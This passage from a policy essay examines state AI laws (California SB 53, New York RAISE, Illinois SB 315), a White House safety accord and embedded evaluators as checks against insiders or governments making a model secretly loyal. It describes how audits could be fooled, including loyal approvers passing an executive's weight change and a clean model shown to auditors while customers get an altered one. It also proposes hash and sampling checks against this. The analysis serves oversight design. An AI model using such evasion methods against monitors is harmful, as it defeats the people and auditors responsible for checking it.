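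The law's protections for staff address this problem more directly. A developer can't punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, which helps employees who suspect the chief executive.

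But SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A data engineer who receives a strange order may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A company could avoid the uncertainty by promising the same protection to all staff and contractors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audit. New York's law therefore shares most of the gaps in California's. It also expressly bars private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson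 Sonsini, whereas California's law lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first American state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and its safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the law creates confidential channels for employees who raise safety concerns.

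The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, requires large developers to hire an outside party each year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary". The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

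This audit checks whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose those rules require two approvals for every change to the weights. The auditor might draw 200 changes from the logs, find that three have only one approval and ask why, which could expose either a careless engineer or an order from the top. But if two loyal subordinates had approved an executive's change, it would look correct in the logs. The auditor is not required to test the model for hidden behaviour, and the company might dispute whether access to the weights is "reasonably necessary" to check compliance.

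The report also goes to the company first, so the person it implicates may be among the first to see it. A company that takes this risk seriously should have the auditor deliver the report to the board committee and write into its framework that the auditor can inspect weights and logs. The audit will then cover that commitment too.

### The White House accord and the evaluator pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The White House calls it "morally binding", so a company that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

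The accord quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* calls for four layers of checks. The first is internal controls on the models, and the second is an internal team that makes sure those controls work. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The fourth is an "independent committee of the board of directors" that hears from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure problems are fixed.

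This is a sensible structure for catching a chief executive, because the outside auditor can reach the board without going through him. However, the controls it names cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that hack other systems, but not tampering by the company's own people. The phrase "operating as intended" also doesn't specify whose intention counts, and a secretly loyal model operates as its principal intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose a narrow audit and still meet its commitment.

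Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could be the best of these checks on a company's leaders, because they see the work as it happens. But both men run the companies that would admit the evaluators, and they or their successors can withdraw the pledges. The evaluators' contract should run for a fixed term, give them the model weights, training data and approval logs, and let only the board committee end it early. It should also let them publish that the company refused them something, even if they can't publish the details.

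### Objections to outside checks

Auditors have a reason to please the company that pays them. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, earned roughly as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington in December 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said there that his state's lawmakers were considering how to prevent such conflicts when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The engrossed Illinois bill forbids the auditor and the company to have a financial interest in each other. It also forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules help, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, or the board committee could hire one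 for a single term of several years.

Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the same panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard. He is right that "audit the company's safety" is too vague. If the logs are sound, an auditor could use today's tools to answer the much narrower question of whether anyone changed the weights without independent approval.

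A dishonest company could show the auditor a clean copy of the model and serve customers a different one. To guard against this, auditors can use their own software to take hashes of the model on the live servers and compare them with the hash of the copy they tested. If 5% of the servers ran an altered model, a random check of 60 would find at least one about 95% of the time. A random check could easily miss an altered model that runs on a few machines for one ministry, so auditors should also check the most sensitive customers' servers individually. They can send test questions through ordinary customer accounts as well, which the company would find harder to recognise as an audit.

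Wider access also creates new insiders. If 20 employees can alter training and the company gives ten auditors the same permissions, 30 people could tamper with it. Auditors can usually do their work without permission to change anything, by reading data and logs and testing copies of the model on the company's machines. The Illinois text lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require the review to take place on their premises. A company could use these restrictions to obstruct an auditor, so the auditor should list them in the report.

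Audits would cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 10% from one that earns $20 million. Schruers also warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The California and Illinois laws largely avoid this by limiting their heaviest duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. As a result, a smaller company can sell a tampered model without any outside check, so its customers have to test it themselves or ask for an audit in the contract.

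### When the attacker is the national government

If an intelligence service secretly recruits an engineer, the company's ordinary controls work against that engineer as they would against anyone else. It is harder to guard against a government when the company's leaders cooperate with it, willingly or under compulsion. Requiring several people to approve a change still helps, because more people know about it and any of them could refuse. Logs help only if the government can't have them altered or sealed. A company with offices abroad could keep a second copy of the log hashes there, although its own government might order it to stop.

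The American state laws offer less protection in this case. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", and Illinois's does the same. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An employee could still report unlawful federal tampering to the state attorney general, which is safer than reporting it to a federal authority when the federal government is the suspect. The White House accord would help little, because its only enforcement is that same government's disapproval. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary security guidance from a federal standards institute and an information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Both would help against China but depend on the federal government's good faith.

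The federal government may also weaken state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill, which would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

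Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. This could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version also adds audits for AI systems that help build new models, and that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

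The European code doesn't depend on the US and Chinese governments, but it does depend on European ones. The AI Act behind it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a government would have most reason to want a loyal model.

Buyers abroad keep the most freedom to act. A European ministry worried about tampering by the US government gains little from using two American suppliers, because that government could tamper with both. It would do better to compare models from different countries, check that one company didn't train its model on the other's output, and write the test questions itself.
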